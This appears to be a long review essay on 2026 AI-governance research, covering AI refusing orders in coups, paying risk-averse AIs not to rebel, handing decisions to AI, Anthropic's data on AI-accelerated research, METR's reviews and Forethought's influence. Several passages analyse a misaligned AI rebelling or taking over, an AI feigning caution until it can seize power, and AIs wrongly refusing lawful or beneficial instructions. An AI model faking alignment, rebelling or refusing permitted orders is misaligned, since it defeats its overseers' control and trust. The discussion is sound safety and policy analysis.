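The AI cannot solve the problem by looking up the right answer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that law is often indeterminate because judges must apply incomplete rules to situations nobody foresaw. But it also warns that AI systems that never contested an established interpretation could create even harder problems.

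An AI that judged every order for itself would also make many mistakes, which is a reason to let it refuse only a narrow set of orders. If it wrongly refused 1% of lawful orders, it would disobey about 100 times in 10,000 lawful orders, perhaps in the middle of a battle, and it might never face a coup. If it judged only orders that could decide who governs the country, and received ten lawful ones, it would probably refuse none of them wrongly at the same error rate.

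Davidson does not propose a solution. The AI could reasonably hold the corps where it is and ask both the president and a second, independent institution to confirm the order. Confirmation from the president alone would be worthless if the president were part of the plot. The AI can check whether the president has invoked the Act without resolving a legal dispute, but people could die during the delay if the insurrection were real.

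Nuclear states already apply a version of this rule by requiring more than one party to commit their nuclear forces, as Stefan Torges notes in *Single points of failure in military AI command*. He expects commanders to welcome safeguards against hackers, because these protect their control, but to resist any that act as a check on their own orders.

In another of Davidson's cases, a legitimate government lawfully orders an AI to connect an entire automated army to one terminal, from which anyone, including a thief, could command it. Nobody shows any bad intent. A narrow power to refuse illegal orders would not help here, and the AI could refuse only by disobeying the government, so legislators would do better to forbid such a terminal in advance.

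### Paying AI systems not to rebel

Specs protect people only if training gives AI the values that developers intended. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a second safeguard in case it does not. Developers would train AI to be cautious about taking risks with resources such as money and computing power, and then pay it to cooperate.

For example, an AI might have to choose between 5 units of resources for certain and a 10% chance of 100. If every unit is worth the same to it, the gamble is worth 10 and the AI takes it. If it values resources at their square root, the gamble is worth 0.1 × √100, or 1.0, and the certain 5 units are worth √5, or about 2.24, so it takes the 5 units.

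A misaligned AI faces a similar choice between a wage and a rebellion that would probably fail. Suppose it only wants to make paperclips. Without a wage, it has little reason not to rebel, because people will modify it or shut it down if it makes paperclips openly. With a wage, it can buy a few paperclips, which it will lose if it rebels and fails. This works even if the AI shares no human goals, as long as it prefers a high chance of a modest amount to a low chance of a vast amount.

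Square-root caution would be too weak in practice, because a successful rebellion could win nearly everything. With a 50% chance of success, the square-root AI would demand more than a quarter of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend a function that levels off:

utility = 1 − e^(−0.01 × wealth in dollars)

Utility on this scale cannot exceed 1, and $394 already gives 0.98, so the rest of the universe would add only 0.02. The payment needed to prevent a rebellion depends on the probabilities the AI assigns to winning and to people paying it.

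| AI's estimate that rebellion would succeed | AI's estimate that people would pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | About $12 |
| 50% | 90% | About $81 |
| 50% | 51% | About $394 |
| 89% | 90% | About $450 |
| 90% | 90% | No payment is enough |

If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill would pay much more than the minimum, partly as a margin for error and partly because AI systems may have interests that matter morally. They would limit how cautious they make AI, because an extremely cautious system would rather steal a nearly certain $10 than work for a larger sum it might not receive.

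Besides paying AIs not to rebel, developers could offer a misaligned AI money to reveal its real goals, which they could then study. They could also fund alignment research by promising to pay once they can tell good work from bad, which they cannot yet do. With the probabilities in the third row, a five-year wait raises the price from $394 to about $633.

As the last row of the table shows, the idea fails against an AI that is at least as confident of winning as of being paid. It is therefore a way to get help from moderately powerful systems before stronger ones exist. It also fails if the AI does not believe the offers. Developers control almost everything a model sees and often test models with invented situations, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is fake. Thornley and MacAskill suggest making real payments, keeping a public record of them and perhaps setting up a trust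 with a legal duty to honour the deals.

The most serious doubt is whether caution would carry over from small gambles to a chance to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill report that in early experiments it carried over to astronomically high stakes "substantially (though imperfectly)". But no experiment can offer a model a real chance to take over, and an ambitious AI could pretend to be cautious until it had one. In the EA Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one reader said they would be surprised if anything like current methods made a superintelligence reliably cautious. The reply was that this is uncertain, but the odds are good enough to justify trying.

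Caution could also make AI less useful. A risk-averse AI that cares about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because it slightly raised the chance of a disaster. In the worst case, it might try to wipe out humanity to rule out an even worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against making a cautious AI solely maximise welfare, and prefer one that follows instructions within firm limits.

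A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that payments would remove warnings, because AI would no longer attempt weak rebellions and would strike only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI that confesses for money gives the same warning without the damage. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* added that anyone who relies on failed takeovers for evidence must accept some chance, perhaps more than 1%, that an attempt succeeds. These are good replies if a misaligned AI takes the offer, but if no AI confesses, developers will not know whether their systems are aligned or refusing to deal.

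The proposal is still attractive because it requires little of developers and does not depend on their getting an AI's goals right. They can check whether a model chooses between small gambles as the formula predicts, which is far easier than checking whether it has good values. They should not relax any other safeguard because of it until they know much more about how caution learned at low stakes generalises.

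### Whether to hand important decisions to AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse had argued that some decisions will come too early to leave to superintelligence. Their argument does not settle who should make later decisions, including what to do with most of the universe.

In 2018 MacAskill imagined a "long reflection", in which perhaps ten billion people would debate such questions for 10,000 years. Some researchers now think AI could complete this reflection in months. Torges disagrees in *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 essay for Forethought. He thinks AI can greatly speed up learning facts, but that people's values change only through experience. For example, if an AI told someone that after long reflection they would want to fill the universe with a particular crystal, hearing this would not make them want to.

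He thinks people could finish in months only by handing nearly all their power to the people they might have become after thousands of years of thought. Those people could seem wiser and still want a world nobody alive today would want to live in. His argument is weaker if there are moral truths, because AI could help discover them, but people would still have to want to act on them.

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger and former visiting scholar at Forethought, is much keener to hand high-stakes decisions to AI. In a September 2026 conversation with Fin Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast, he defended this as the most likely route to a great future. He thinks that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and that drifting without direction would be barely better. His alternative is to build AI that people trust to do moral philosophy. He leans towards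 telling it to do what is objectively good rather than what people would want on reflection, though he expects the two to converge eventually.

They also discussed an argument from democracy that if digital minds deserve political rights and greatly outnumber people, equal votes would put them in charge. With ten billion people and a trillion digital minds, people would have about 1% of the vote. But the outcome would depend on who creates the digital minds. A company could create enough of them to form a majority, so the argument supports protecting digital minds more clearly than giving each of them a vote.

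The main difficulty with Adelstein's plan is that people may be unable to tell whether an AI has become better than they are at philosophy. A chess program's strength shows in whether it wins, and a computer can check a mathematical proof, but moral arguments have no comparable test. If people reject every AI whose conclusions seem strange, they will select for systems that repeat what they already believe, while accepting strange conclusions would leave them little protection against a misaligned system that argues well. One possible solution is to have AI design the tests for better AI, but Moorhouse doubted that this would work well enough.

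A more cautious approach is to let AI complete tasks, such as driving a car, while people continue to govern. The distinction is clear for a single car but harder to apply as AI takes on more tasks. An AI that drafts a budget, estimates its effects and answers the minister's questions has only completed tasks, yet the minister may have little left to decide. Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed handover through gradual disempowerment.

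They also asked whether people should be able to take control back. For now, that question matters more than whether AI would govern well, because nobody can test AI's moral judgment in advance. A government that lets AI set interest rates for a year can compare the results with its forecasts and withdraw the power, but it could not take back permanent control of the army.

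## Research groups inside AI companies and policy institutes, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each set up a team to study what would follow if their AI research sped up sharply, and the Institute for Security and Technology started work on the same problem from outside the companies. AI companies will be the first to find out how fast the research is moving, because they use their newest systems on it before anyone outside has seen them. People can slow the research down, or take a power back from AI, only if they find this out in time.

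### The Anthropic Institute and its agenda

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026 under Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also became the company's Head of Public Benefit. The institute brought together the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams. Its announced hires included Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to lead work on AI and the rule of law, and the economist Anton Korinek, to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity. A separate public policy team handles subjects on which the company already has a position, such as export controls.

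In May Anthropic (2026) published the institute's research agenda. Three of its four areas are the economy, security threats, and how AI affects the people and organisations that use it. The fourth is AI-driven research, where the institute wants to know how people could keep control of AI systems that develop their own successors. It also wants to know what a company would have to measure to tell how fast its AI research is going overall, and whether those measurements could give early warning of recursive self-improvement.

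The institute also asks, "How do we run a 'fire drill' for an intelligence explosion?" It has in mind an exercise that tests the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. For example, organisers might tell a board one morning that the newest model has doubled the pace of research within a month and that a rival is close behind. The directors would have until evening to decide whether to continue training. They might discover that nobody knows which official to call, or that only one engineer can stop the training run. The AI Futures Project had already used war games to write its scenarios, but a drill is more useful if the players are the people who would make the real decisions.

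The institute's agenda also covers where people could intervene to slow an intelligence explosion. The institute leaves open whether governments or companies should hold that power. A company has direct access to the evidence and can act within hours, but stopping would lose it money and perhaps its lead. Governments can stop every company in their territory, but they learn what is happening later and might use the power for their own ends.

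It says its findings will shape Anthropic's decisions and will increasingly inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

### What Anthropic measured in its own work

On 4 June Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself*, which contains data that Anthropic had not released before.

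| Measure | Result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025 | It shows who wrote the code, not how much the code was worth |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | It almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Research staff's estimates of their own output, March 2026 | Median of 4 times what they would produce without AI | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
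| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks, May 2026 | 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months | Another copy of Claude judged success |
| Next research step, where the researcher had gone astray | The best model's suggestion was better in 64% of 129 moments | Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor |
| Next research step, where the researcher had chosen well | Models' suggestions were better in about 20% of 127 moments | This was a check on whether the judge favoured the models |

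"Merged" code is code the company has accepted into its shared codebase. Engineers also plan, discuss and interpret results, so eight times as much merged code does not mean eight times as much research. If research output were proportional to the cube root of the amount of code and all other work stayed the same, an eightfold increase in code would double output. If half of the new code were padding, output would rise only about 1.6-fold.

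Kwa, a researcher at METR, did a more careful version of this calculation (Kwa 2026). He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output at Anthropic, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Favaro and Clark think the true gain was somewhat lower. The strongest interpretation of the estimate is that AI helped as much as if every employee did four hours' work in each hour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely.

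Part of the difficulty is that AI can increase the speed of work more than its value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic reports that in April Claude made over 800 fixes that cut a class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of output would exaggerate their value.

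The test of research judgment matters most for an intelligence explosion, because choosing what to try next is the work people have gone longest without handing to AI. Anthropic took real sessions in which researchers investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found moments when the researcher took a wrong turn. It showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposed step was better than the one the human took.

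A model with no better judgment than the researchers could still do well on this test, because Anthropic had selected the researchers' mistakes. If the results from the original and second sets of moments held generally, the model would choose better than the human more than half the time only if researchers went astray at over two-thirds of their decisions. The improvement between models is more informative. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the original comparisons and the best of April 2026 won 64%, although with 129 moments each percentage could easily be off by eight points.

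A model can also choose individual steps well but run a whole project badly. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded the agents' attempts. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. In the October TasteVal results, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, so this weakness may already be smaller on problems with a clear measure of success.

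### Three futures and a conditional offer to pause

Favaro and Clark describe three ways the trend could go. In the first, progress levels off, perhaps because good research judgment requires a new idea or because chips and electricity run short. Society would still change greatly as people put existing models to use. Favaro and Clark consider this future unlikely because none of the abilities they can measure has started to level off.

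In the second future, which they think is the most likely on present evidence, AI does most of the work while people choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. Whatever had not sped up would limit progress, a principle that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If human review takes a fifth of the time needed to produce software, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole process only fivefold. Anthropic already has this problem, since its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

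In the third future, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace of progress depends only on computing power and how efficiently the systems use it. Favaro and Clark are least certain about alignment in this future. Capable and well-aligned models might find safety methods that people have missed, or might have the wisdom to stop. But the occasional misbehaviour of present models could also grow from one generation to the next until people lost control. Drug trials and elections would still take time, so many people's daily lives might change more slowly than the laboratories.

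Favaro and Clark would like the world to have the option of slowing down. They say Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This would require:

- well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions
- a way for each to check that the others had stopped
- agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes

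They warn that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. They think that if Anthropic stopped alone, it would mainly change which company was in front. The institute has promised to help develop the verification methods. A month later, the AI Futures Project's Plan A offered a detailed solution to the verification problem.

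Critics doubted that Anthropic meant it. Nolan noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) that the company had filed confidential papers for its stock market listing only the week before. In February it had also dropped a pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said at the time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using safety to win regulations that would slow its rivals. The company denies this.

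In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call to slow down was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a pause would work. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw some marketing in the essay but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

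Mollick's reading fits the evidence best. A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to publish the unflattering 20% result, even in a footnote. But the offer to pause requires nothing of Anthropic until its rivals agree, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do. Stronger evidence would be a step Anthropic can take alone, such as letting inspectors test verification methods in its own data centres or publishing the conditions under which it would stop.

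### OpenAI's Strategic Futures team

OpenAI chose an outsider, Dean Ball, to lead its team. He had been a senior policy adviser on AI at the White House and often criticized both the industry and the government, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He started in July under Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who said that they would not always agree, "which is a good thing". Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball* notes that the team works on internal governance as well as public proposals such as draft laws. Ball also listed catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement and jobs among the team's subjects, in a statement quoted in Awesome Capital's *OpenAI Taps Trump's Former AI Adviser For New Strategy Role* (2026).

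In his opening post of 20 August, Ball argues that concentration of power is, in the long run, the largest and most serious risk from AI. Forethought's research on coups had already stressed that rulers need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Ball adds that rulers need workers to pay taxes. If a government could rely on autonomous weapons, automated offices and taxes on data centres instead, it would no longer need popular consent.

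A government's dependence on taxes gives ordinary workers some power. Suppose that workers and their employers supply 90% of a government's revenue. A long general strike would leave it unable to pay its army. If data centres supplied the 90% and machines did the policing, the same strike would cost the government a tenth of its revenue. This change could happen without anyone plotting a coup or breaking a law, and Ball warns that people could lose their power while elections continued as usual. His argument is therefore closer to the worry about gradual disempowerment than to the one about coups.

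One objection is that an automated state would still depend on the companies that own the data centres. The state would then bargain with a few firms, including Ball's employer, instead of with millions of people. Ball accepts that no company or small group of companies should control the economy. He wants powerful institutions to check one another, as the founders of the United States intended, and rejects complete decentralisation because it could let any malicious person harm millions.

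He sets out six principles for the team:

- People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even at some cost to security and economic growth.
- They should be responsible for any misuse.
- A few serious risks require collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible.
- Laws should favour individuals and small organisations over central power where they can.
- Human institutions should continue to direct world affairs, even if they change in ways that would seem strange today.
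- When AI takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders, somebody must be able to trace it to a responsible person or organisation, but people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings.

Ball admits that these principles conflict. If an AI agent empties a stranger's bank account, the police need to know who sent it, but a record that identifies the user also ends that user's anonymity. A service could keep the identity sealed until a court orders its release. This would protect most users as long as the courts were independent, but Ball's larger worry is that the courts might not be independent.

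The team has the same main fear as Forethought but leans towards different remedies. Stefan Torges would limit governments' use of AI by law and have it logged in detail, and Tom Davidson and his colleagues would give several institutions access to the strongest systems. Ball starts instead from the rights of individual users. Plan A, with inspectors in every large data centre, would be hard to call narrow or modest, but Ball's third principle could allow it if nothing smaller would prevent a catastrophe. His principles do not cover two of the outside institutes' interests, the treatment of digital minds and the value of the very distant future.

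The post contains no limit that OpenAI itself would accept. Ball speaks only for himself, which gives him some of the freedom of an independent researcher but also means that none of the six principles binds OpenAI. He made one concession to an outside institute by renaming the blog *Intelligence Age* so that readers would not confuse it with the AI Futures Project.

### Deciding which signs should trigger a response

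The Institute for Security and Technology announced its $875,000 programme with the Future of Life Institute on 11 August. It wants to settle what should trigger oversight of self-improving AI, since many experts agree that oversight is needed but have not agreed on the trigger.

Krystal Jackson, who leads the work, previously developed risk thresholds for advanced AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked at the US government's cybersecurity agency. She plans to write guidance on managing these risks together with AI developers and researchers. Because the institute expects self-improvement to build up gradually, she will have to choose signs of it that people can detect while each change still looks ordinary.

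In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a company and an evaluator with access to its private data can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, rival governments will find it even harder to agree.

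One improvement would be to base triggers on probabilities. For example, a rule could apply once independent experts see at least a one-in-four chance that AI has doubled the pace of research. It would take effect earlier than a rule that requires an actual doubling, and no one would have to settle whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1. It would also cause more false alarms, so the first response should be mild, such as more frequent reporting, with a pause reserved for stronger evidence.

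The programme is outside the companies but still subject to outside influences, because it needs the companies' goodwill to learn what happens inside them and its partner has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said at the launch that self-improvement "will compress years of AI development into days". His claim is much more confident than the evidence justifies, since training a leading model can take months and nobody knows how far AI could shorten the process.

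### What companies can see and what outsiders can check

Access to a company's unreleased models can change whether researchers conclude that AI progress has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models that METR examined in the autumn make that explanation untenable.

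Companies have reasons to keep such evidence private, and outsiders can partly make up for it.

| What a company can see | Why it might not publish | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of unreleased models | They show rivals how far ahead it is | Run agreed tests on those models in confidence |
| Computing power used at each stage of training | It reveals which methods work | Inspect the records, or estimate totals from spending |
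| How much its staff rely on AI | It involves trade secrets and employees' privacy | Review the survey questions and repeat the survey |
| Estimates close to a safety threshold | They may alarm investors or regulators | Compare the private and public versions |

METR's reviews show that outside checks can find mistakes. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on private evidence, including a survey of staff. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged later, but judged that the report had not established it.

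In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

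Here the public wording made progress sound slower than the private evidence did, which counts against the simplest version of the charge that Anthropic exaggerates to attract investors. A company may overstate progress to raise its value before a stock market listing, or understate it to stay below a safety threshold. Readers who see only the published version can't tell which motive, if either, affected it.

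METR's autumn study went further than any earlier outside assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". People who favour a slowdown should take that reason seriously, since publishing a better training method would help every developer build AI faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's profits. As a safeguard, METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

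METR's independence is also in dispute. Salvaggio says it has close ties to the industry it monitors, and notes that its report appeared shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. He adds that its measurements favour problems with checkable answers, the kind companies now train their models to solve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided its models free. METR held about fifteen interviews and put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the study.

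An evaluator that refuses payment still faces pressure, because a company it offends may deny it access in future. However, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports and kept its access. A legal right of access would protect evaluators better.

Legislators have begun to ask for the missing evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena it. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic declined, again because publication could help other developers. Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that this risk was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

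Byrne is right that keeping a method from competitors does not require keeping it from Parliament. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and most committee members would need technical help to judge what they read. But the committee could bring in an independent expert and then tell the public only whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, which would give rivals nothing useful.

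## What the institutes have influenced and how their work can be judged

AI companies hold evidence that outsiders cannot see. The independent institutes publish most of their work, but it is hard to tell whether it changes what anyone does. Forethought has made the most detailed claims about its own influence, so it is the best institute to examine.

Forethought's theory is that researchers should work on neglected questions, publish for specialists, and then help particular people act on the results. After the coups paper came out, for example, Stefan Torges worked on his policy proposals and on research plans for detecting secret loyalties. For 2026, Forethought also planned to ask AI companies to protect their models against tampering as well as theft, and to give its work on military command to organisations better placed to influence armies.

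### Money, staff and output

Forethought started with two donors. It raised $5.2 million from private donors and institutions in the year before its late-2025 appeal, according to its page on Manifund, a website where people raise money for projects. Forethought does not name its largest backers there. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and Coefficient Giving have evaluated Forethought and recommend it to donors they know.

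At the time of the appeal, Forethought had enough money to run on a $4.1 million budget until mid-December 2026. It asked for another $3.9 million so that it could spend $5.1 million in 2026 and keep operating until June 2027. In October 2026 it had 13 staff, about as many as the smaller budget allowed. One of them, Avi Parrack, had left by November, when Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter called him a former researcher.

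By late November, Forethought's *Our research* page listed 82 pieces, ranging from long papers to short essays. The total probably includes older work that Forethought hosts, such as Lukas Finnveden's project lists from 2024. It measures effort and gives little indication of influence.

### The effects Forethought claims

Forethought's researchers contributed to an international review of AI's abilities and risks, which is the easiest claim to confirm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar as authors. It also lists Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and expects a much slower transition. The author list does not show that Forethought's researchers changed any of the report's conclusions.

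The claim about 80,000 Hours is also fairly well supported. Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's most pressing problems. The careers group announced the ranking in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (80,000 Hours, 2025) in June 2025, two months after the coups paper. It put AI-enabled power grabs near the top and gave secret loyalties as a reason for concern, but did not mention Forethought in the announcement. Its website now lists extreme power concentration second, after loss of control.

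This influence matters because people use the ranking to choose careers. However, 80,000 Hours has ties to Forethought. MacAskill cofounded 80,000 Hours, and Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups paper, also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration. 80,000 Hours had already listed "risks of stable totalitarianism" as an emerging problem, so Forethought probably helped to move an existing concern up the ranking and reframe it. 80,000 Hours also said it was unsure how likely or severe power grabs would be, and that the problem might turn out to be less pressing than it thought.

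Forethought's claim about a venture capital fund is harder to confirm. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, founded the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund to invest in companies that make AI safer. On the same page, Forethought says both that its research "helped to catalyze" the fund and that it "led to the creation of" the fund, a much stronger claim. Ralston did not mention Forethought when he announced the fund in *Accelerating Safely*, but he asked for forecasting tools, early warning of new pathogens and better ways to negotiate treaties. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt had recommended all of these in their paper on AI tools. The overlap makes some influence plausible, but many people in AI safety wanted the same tools.

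The fund's direct effect is probably small so far. It makes initial investments of $100,000, according to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. One company it backs verifies where an AI model is running, which could help inspectors enforce a treaty, and another writes insurance standards for AI agents. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston concedes that for-profit companies are unlikely to solve some of the gravest dangers, including permanent authoritarian rule.

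Forethought says the same paper on AI tools "informed" a fellowship at the Future of Life Foundation. The foundation offered researchers and engineers $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks working on AI tools for reasoning and coordination. Its announcement, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, discusses much the same topics as the paper but doesn't name it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that the foundation had supported Cotton-Barratt's work, so it was already interested in the subject and may have influenced the paper as much as the paper influenced the fellowship.

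Advice to AI companies could be the institutes' most important influence, but it has the weakest public evidence. Forethought says that its research has "fed into AI companies' plans" and that it advises staff at leading companies on the risks it has described. Some of this advice concerned model specs. Forethought does not name the companies or identify any decision that changed. Confidentiality may explain this, since a company is unlikely to seek advice from people who publicise its problems, but it means that outsiders have only Forethought's own account.

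### What the endorsements are worth

Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave Forethought money from a budget that Manifund lets him distribute. The donation page quotes him: "I think Forethought does great work, and am happy to support it." In his full comment on Manifund, which is much more qualified, he said he had "not personally engaged much" with the work and relied on the opinions of people he respected. He believed the research on coups had been somewhat influential and that important people at Anthropic and DeepMind thought highly of it. He also said that his grant was not critical to Forethought and that he had found nothing better to spend the money on.

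On Forethought's donation page, Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy and now at Anthropic, calls it the best institution in the world for ambitious macrostrategy. He knows the work well and commented on a draft of the paper on AI tools. But the field is tiny, so the best institution in it could still have little effect. Zach Freitas-Groff of Longview and Daniel Kokotajlo also endorse Forethought on the page.

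The safety researcher Ethan Perez offers more direct evidence, because he reports a specific effect on his own work. He wrote on Manifund that Forethought had been among the biggest influences on his research and had raised several areas that he and some of his collaborators had not considered or prioritised. The evidence would be stronger if he had named the projects he started as a result.

### Whether the conclusions outrun the evidence

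Around October 2026, a reader named Serhat commented on the Manifund page, criticising Forethought's standards of evidence. Serhat noted that the estimate of *r* for computer vision ranged from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes the threshold for an explosion. The coups paper, Serhat wrote, described plausible threats without showing which were most likely or how anyone could test the proposed safeguards. Serhat also objected that publications, citations, podcast views and influence among like-minded researchers do not show that any risk has fallen. Forethought had not replied there by the start of December.

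The first criticism is unfair to the paper, since Eth and Davidson published the range themselves and did not treat an explosion as certain. It is fairer when applied to how Forethought summarises its research. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought a century of progress in a decade was more likely than not, given several conditions. But Forethought writes on its *About us* page that once AI can replace human researchers, "we will see very rapid technological development". Someone who reads only that summary will be more confident than the paper justifies.

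View counts don't measure how much an interview influenced people. MacAskill's first interview about the intelligence explosion had 140,000 views on YouTube, and was the most popular episode 80,000 Hours had released at the time. If one view in a thousand led someone to change careers, the interview moved 140 people into the field, but it could have had as many views without moving anyone if all the viewers already agreed with him.

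Critics also complain that longtermist research has produced few new things to do. They say the old Forethought Foundation ran for six years without finding a new and practical way to improve the far future. The complaint is partly misdirected, because the foundation mainly supported academic research. The new group has been more practical. In an interview recorded in February 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill discussed several proposals. Engineers could already test one of them, making deals with AI systems that may be misaligned. But the achievements listed on Forethought's donation page do not include a law or a company safeguard based on its research.

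Forethought has named four ways it could fail. Its researchers could make mistakes or choose the wrong questions. Nobody might act on their good ideas. It might not attract or keep the best people, or it might be too slow if AGI arrives extremely soon. Forethought seeks outside criticism to catch mistakes, and Torges's job is meant to keep good ideas from going unused. The list barely covers a fifth danger, that people act on a mistaken idea and make things worse.

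### Whether large donors should save for the intelligence explosion

Advice about money shows that danger most clearly. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (30 July 2026), MacAskill and Davidson discussed early-stage research and argued that large donors should invest most of their money now and spend it during the explosion. They reasoned that donors who expect transformative AI should also expect returns of plausibly 10 to 100 times their investment. Charities now struggle to hire good people quickly, but AI workers could remove that limit. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions might also find "crazy philanthropic bargains".

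In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. A week after the episode came out, Carol N (2026) replied on behalf of Manifund in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that 30% to 50% would be better. For a donor with a $1 billion budget, that is $300–500 million instead of $50 million.

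Carol N argues mainly that other donors' money will grow too, because many of them already own shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits, the $1 billion becomes $10 billion. But if others are waiting to give $100 billion a year, and that also grows tenfold, the donor will supply only about 1% of a trillion dollars. If influence depends on a donor's share of the total, waiting reduces it 50-fold.

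A less extreme assumption is that the total benefit grows with the square root of total spending. On Carol N's numbers, giving $1 billion now would then do about 2.6 times as much good as giving $10 billion later, and waiting would be better only if a dollar bought about seven times as much during the explosion as it does today. Cheap AI labour could make that possible. If all donors together gave $100 billion in the later year instead of $1 trillion, waiting would be slightly better even if a dollar bought no more than it does today.

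A stronger reason to spend early is that new organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and donors learn from seeing which grants succeed. MacAskill himself worried that learning to give well on a large scale may take real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can speed up. One reader added that some preparations for disaster, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories, also need a long lead time.

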